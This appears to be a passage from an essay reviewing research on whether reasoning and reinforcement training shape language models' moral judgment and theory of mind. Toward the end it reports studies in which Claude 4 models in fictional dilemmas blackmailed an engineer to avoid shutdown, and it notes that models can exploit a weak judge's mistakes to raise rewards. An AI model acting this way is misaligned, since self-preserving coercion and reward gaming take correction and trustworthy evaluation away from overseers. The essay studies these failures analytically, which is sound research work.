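The four questions that Claude failed involved objects in plain sight. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while he is away. Adu should see the flower when he returns, but Claude called the story a classic false-belief test and predicted that he would look on the chest. No model got full marks on any of the four questions. The researchers suspect that they require picturing the scene. If so, the models have a limitation that reasoning did not overcome.

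One pattern in the benchmark results that the paper collects from earlier work looks more like a habit than limited capability. On one set of stories, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy on false beliefs from 62.5% to 99.5% but reduced its accuracy on true beliefs from 65.5% to 28.5%, leaving its average at 64%. With more effort, the model seems to have become more likely to answer that a character was mistaken, whether or not the story supported it. This did not happen with o1, whose accuracy on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49%.

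The idea that reasoning adds reliability resembles Bangera and Gupta's finding in arithmetic that RLVR changed a model's answers much more than its internal representation of mistakes. But the evidence on theory of mind is weaker because it compares Claude with thinking on and off. Claude has had all of its training in both cases, so the comparison can't show what RLVR added. The theory-of-mind researchers recommend the test already used in mathematics, which compares a base model with its RLVR-trained version over many attempts at each question.

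### Failures that newer models have overcome

Several failures that once looked like basic limits have become less common. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) showed that small changes to a false-belief story, such as making a container transparent, could make GPT-3.5 answer incorrectly. Reasoning models now correctly answer most new questions built on the same principles, although they still have trouble with transparent containers.

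Models may have memorised the standard tests, which makes progress on them less informative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that these tests and their answers were often in the models' training data. The altered stories are better evidence because they were newly written.

At least one apparent limit in capability came from how the models answered. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most theory-of-mind tests but did worse at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Later work attributed this to excessive caution about committing to an answer rather than an inability to infer what the speaker knew. The hypothesis predicts the opposite problem in reasoning models, that they will commit too readily.

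Models still have difficulty turning an inference into action. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that process images and text on tasks that required coordinating through nonverbal signals. Telling the models how many levels of belief to consider did not reliably change their behaviour. Most failed to produce consistent signals, and their partners often failed to act on the signals they did receive. The paper does not establish whether these failures come from the models' architecture or could be fixed by reinforcement learning on the outcome.

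Limited capability therefore explains failures to track changing beliefs, picture a scene and coordinate with others better than it explains failures to notice moral considerations, which even small models can list. When a newer model gives the friend poor advice, it can probably list the relevant considerations but selects and weighs them poorly. A lack of suitable training could explain that as easily as a bad habit could.

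## Scarce moral data and rewards as an explanation

A model that can list the right considerations but weighs them badly may have had little practice at weighing, because few moral questions in its training came with a reliable reward. If that shortage is the whole problem, training directly on moral questions should fix it, and developers could leave the mathematics and the long reasoning traces as they are.

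### Too few examples, or no trustworthy reward

Training data may contain too few good replies to people like the friend who asked about padded expenses. Or it may contain plenty, but training may lack a reliable way to score the model's own attempts. More examples of good advice would help with the first problem but not the second.

Pretraining data contains many examples of moral argument, in novels, advice columns and disputes about right and wrong. Even Mistral 7B could list most of the considerations that philosophers thought mattered.

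Adding labelled examples doesn't always help either. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, trained BERT, an early and very small language model, to classify situations by the moral value at stake, such as fairness or authority. Increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 210,000 did not improve accuracy on new situations in one dataset and improved it only slightly in the other, while accuracy at telling positive from negative sentences kept rising towards 100%.

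Liu and colleagues attribute the limited accuracy to the gap between wording and moral meaning. One of their datasets labels both kicking a child out of his birthday party and hiding cannabis use from one's mother as subversion of authority. Many people would call the first a matter of kindness, so doubtful labels may also have contributed. Modern models might do better with the same data.

*Where and What to Reward?* comes closer to separating the two shortages because it varied the prompts and the reward independently. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, then had a judge model compare their conversational replies with a fixed set of alternatives. The table shows the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's reply. The base model scored 4.3%.

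| Training prompts | Reward for a correct final answer | Reward model scores the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Open-ended conversation | – | 61.2 |

With mathematics prompts, switching to the reward model added only about 4 points, probably because good solutions differ little in ways a reader would care about. With questions from many subjects, it added 13. Keeping the reward model but moving from mathematics to conversation added 27. The model needed both suitable prompts and a reward that reflected the quality of its replies. More checkable questions would not have made up for lacking these, since an existing model trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3.

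The gains on checkable subjects depended much less on either choice. But RLVR in one subject does not always help in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved puzzle solving but often made models worse at code. In *Where and What to Reward?*, however, mathematics training raised the score on one set of programming problems from 58.5% to 82.9%. The effect seems to depend on the model and the training setup.

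Scarce pretraining data is a poor explanation for weak moral advice, and it can't explain the losses on code, which is abundant in pretraining text. Base models might need separate training on subjects that are rare in that text.

### Rewards from a checklist

A trustworthy moral reward needs a source, and one candidate is the list of criteria that philosophers wrote for each dilemma in MOREBENCH. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* used these lists to train models with rubric rewards. With $w_j$ as the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ equal to 1 if a judge model finds what the criterion describes in the reply and 0 if not, the reward is

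$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j m_j}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j} - \frac{\sum_{w_j<0} |w_j| m_j}{\sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|}$$

The four criteria suggested earlier for the friend's question give +3 for mentioning that the colleague could lose her job, +3 in total for two other useful points, and −3 for recommending a threat. A reply that mentions only the job loss gets 3/6, or 0.5. If it also recommends a threat, it gets 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. A blank reply gets zero, whereas the benchmark's own scoring would give it 33 out of 100 for doing no harm.

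Under this formula, each extra consideration can only raise the first term, so adding a trivial worry doesn't lower a reply's score unless a negative criterion covers it. The reward therefore favours long lists, and a model could learn from it to enumerate cases, even without training on mathematics.

Training requires a huge number of grades, and the researchers found GPT-5 too slow and expensive to supply them all. They had GPT-5 grade a varied set of sample answers, fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce those grades, and used the smaller model to produce the rewards.

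The researchers also wanted to know whether moral training needs an algorithm that preserves variety. GRPO and its refinement, DAPO, both push a model towards whatever earns the most reward. FlowRL instead aims to make each reply's probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the reply's reward. With $\beta = 10$, a reply with a reward of 0.7 would be about 2.7 times as likely as one with 0.6, while a pure reward maximiser would always choose the first. They expected FlowRL to do better on dilemmas with several defensible answers.

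| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, dilemmas | Qwen2.5-7B, assigned theory | Llama-3.1-8B, dilemmas | Llama-3.1-8B, assigned theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Every method improved on the starting model, as the shortage explanation predicts. DAPO and plain GRPO both maximise reward, but DAPO beat FlowRL and FlowRL beat GRPO. The details of each algorithm may therefore matter more here than whether it preserves variety.

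I would expect some of the improvement to be less impressive than it looks.

The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the dilemmas but only 69% of the time on the scenarios with an assigned ethical theory. Guessing on yes-or-no criteria would produce about 50% agreement. Yet DAPO's gains were just as large on the theory scenarios. A model can raise its reward by exploiting a judge's mistakes, so large gains under a weak judge are suspect. The paper also doesn't explain how it divided the scenarios between training and testing, so some of the gains may come from training on the test scenarios.

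To explain DAPO's success, the researchers plotted 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions so that answers with similar meanings appeared close together. In the six examples they show, solutions to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas formed one.

The rubric alone may have produced this result. A moral answer scores highly only if it covers the points in the rubric, so high-scoring answers to the same dilemma will discuss much the same things, whereas a mathematical solution can use any method that reaches the right number.

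The trained models' replies were very similar. In one dilemma, a brand gives a fashion blogger a poor-quality dress and offers career opportunities in return for a positive review. The paper shows six replies, two from each of three training methods. All six list considerations, set out the pros and cons of two options, and recommend writing an honest but constructive review and speaking privately with the brand. Opposite conclusions can receive similar scores under MOREBENCH's criteria, so the criteria did not require this recommendation. Without replies from the untrained models, it is unclear whether the training created this pattern or the models already followed it.

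### Rewards for good arguments

Instead of using a checklist, a developer could reward whichever moral argument is better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* tried this with a small Gemma 4 model and dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each dilemma and assigned ethical theory. It then compared all 28 possible pairs twice, reversing the order the second time, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order. Training then made the winning arguments more likely.

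The model was a reasonable judge of arguments before this training. When people had rated one argument much higher than another, the model chose the higher-rated one 93% of the time, excluding pairs on which it had no consistent preference. It did so only 55% of the time when the ratings were similar, which is little better than guessing.

The researchers then tested the trained model on other moral questions:

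| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became steadier and more direct, but its judgment did not improve. Its arguments used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often. If the friend wrote in about her colleague's "fraud", such a model might give her a firmer verdict without asking whether fraud was the right word. The researchers suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict will use the premises in the prompt, since the reward does not penalise false ones.

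The drop on fables is small, and the researchers trained each version of the model only once. Still, the result weakens the simplest version of the shortage explanation, in which any plausible moral reward would help. Rewarding this model for persuasive argument gave it plenty of moral practice but increased its confidence without improving its accuracy.

This result also poses a problem for the habit hypothesis, because the model became more decisive through training that contained no mathematics. A moral reward can evidently produce a habit of presenting one verdict as settled.

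In the main experiment, training adjusted only the visible answers. In a second version, it also adjusted the reasoning traces. The second model reasoned for longer on everyday advice questions and accepted the user's framing 5.8 percentage points more often than the first, although it did about 2 points better on the fables.

### Moral rewards under pressure

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) tested whether moral training holds up when a prompt pushes against it. The models played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that copied their previous move. Some earned only the game's payoffs, while others also earned a reward for moral actions or a grade from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the moral quality of their reasoning.

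Singh then gave the models 30 short stories with four possible actions each, and sometimes told them to adopt a persona that dismisses ethics. Each action had a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harm, deception and similar faults. For the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, the personas raised the average score by 0.162 before training, 0.153 after training on payoffs alone, and 0.031 after training with graded reasoning.

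A larger experiment, with 205 stories, helps to separate examples from rewards. The personas now appeared in a quarter of the training episodes. One group of models received random rewards for the same kind of practice, and the personas still raised their scores by 0.168, compared with 0.175 for the untrained model and 0.030 for models with graded reasoning. Exposure without a meaningful reward therefore did almost nothing. (The control doesn't show what fine-tuning on good examples would have done, because a random reward gives a model no good behaviour to imitate.)

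Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on yes-or-no moral questions fell from 78.0% to 66.5% after training with either kind of moral reward, but hardly changed after training on payoffs alone. Singh found that the drop came from changed answers rather than formatting errors. A smaller Gemma model's accuracy rose slightly, so moral training does not always reduce accuracy.

Gemma-2-27B already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, and in the larger experiment only 10 of 3,040 attempts earned the reward for moral actions. The personas' effect still fell to 0.045 after training with this reward. A very small amount of moral reward may have been enough to cause the drop, but Singh acknowledges that, for this reward, the experiment cannot rule out some other feature of the training as the cause. The judge that graded the reasoning was also not validated against human moral judgments.

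### Training on reasons

The most encouraging results for direct moral training come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They considered three possible causes: training that accidentally encouraged the misbehaviour, a side effect of training for other abilities, and gaps in safety training. The second resembles the habit hypothesis, and the third resembles the shortage explanation.

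Anthropic's researchers now favour the explanation that Claude 4 misbehaved in test dilemmas because its safety training didn't cover situations like them. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas had the model acting on its own with software tools. To see what would fill the gap, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in the dilemmas.

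| Fine-tuning examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples resemble the friend's question. In them, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm, and the model helps them think it through. Although these examples looked little like the test, they worked as well as a set of text 28 times larger that was written to resemble it.

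The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. In the final preparation step, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. So good examples may have been scarce, even if examples in general were not.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. A large enough set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training on dilemmas similar to the test improved behavior less in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

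These results fit the shortage explanation well, but they don't rule out harm from training on mathematics. Part of the argument against such a side effect is that the improvements persisted and even grew during reinforcement learning. But that training used tasks about avoiding harm, not mathematics or code, so it did not test whether rewarding correct answers would undo the improvements. The dilemmas also have a clearly wrong option, and a model that never blackmails anyone could still give the friend poor advice.

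Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is less optimistic about such training, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw signs of this themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one dilemma when the AI in it had a different name, and models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think.

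The two accounts are compatible, since training on explained reasons could generalise well while most other alignment training does not. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some further grounds for optimism. In that study, AI agents developed training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on larger models. But each of those failures already had a public benchmark to guide the agents, whereas no such benchmark exists for good advice to the friend.

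### Measuring the habits before and after

If a model gave better advice after moral training, that would fit both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to count how often each of the three habits appears in the model's reasoning before and after the training.

If the advice improved while the habits stayed the same, a shortage of moral data and rewards would be the better explanation. If the habits faded, and the advice improved most where they faded most, that would support the habit hypothesis. If the advice improved as the habits grew stronger, that would be evidence against the habits being harmful.

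None of these studies made that comparison, though *Teaching Claude Why* includes two suggestive examples. Before the advice training, a model facing shutdown moved quickly from its goal to blackmail. Afterwards, it went through five options one by one and chose to comply with the shutdown. But the researchers picked these examples as illustrations, and a count over many traces could show a different pattern.

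In a second test, researchers could give the same moral training to two copies of a base model, one of which had first gone through RLVR on mathematics. If mathematics training merely fails to teach moral judgment, both copies should end up about equally good at it. If it instils harmful habits, the copy trained on mathematics should learn moral judgment more slowly or end up worse at it.

*Where and What to Reward?* ran a similar experiment on conversation instead of moral questions. On one test of open-ended replies, the model trained only on conversation scored 61.2, while a copy trained on mathematics before the same conversation training scored 48.8, and one trained on mathematics afterward scored 52.2. These scores suggest that mathematics training interfered with conversation, but on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended replies, both copies scored about 80, slightly above the conversation-only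 model's 79.4. Because the two tests gave conflicting results and the models wrote no long reasoning traces, the experiment doesn't settle whether mathematics training interferes with moral judgment.
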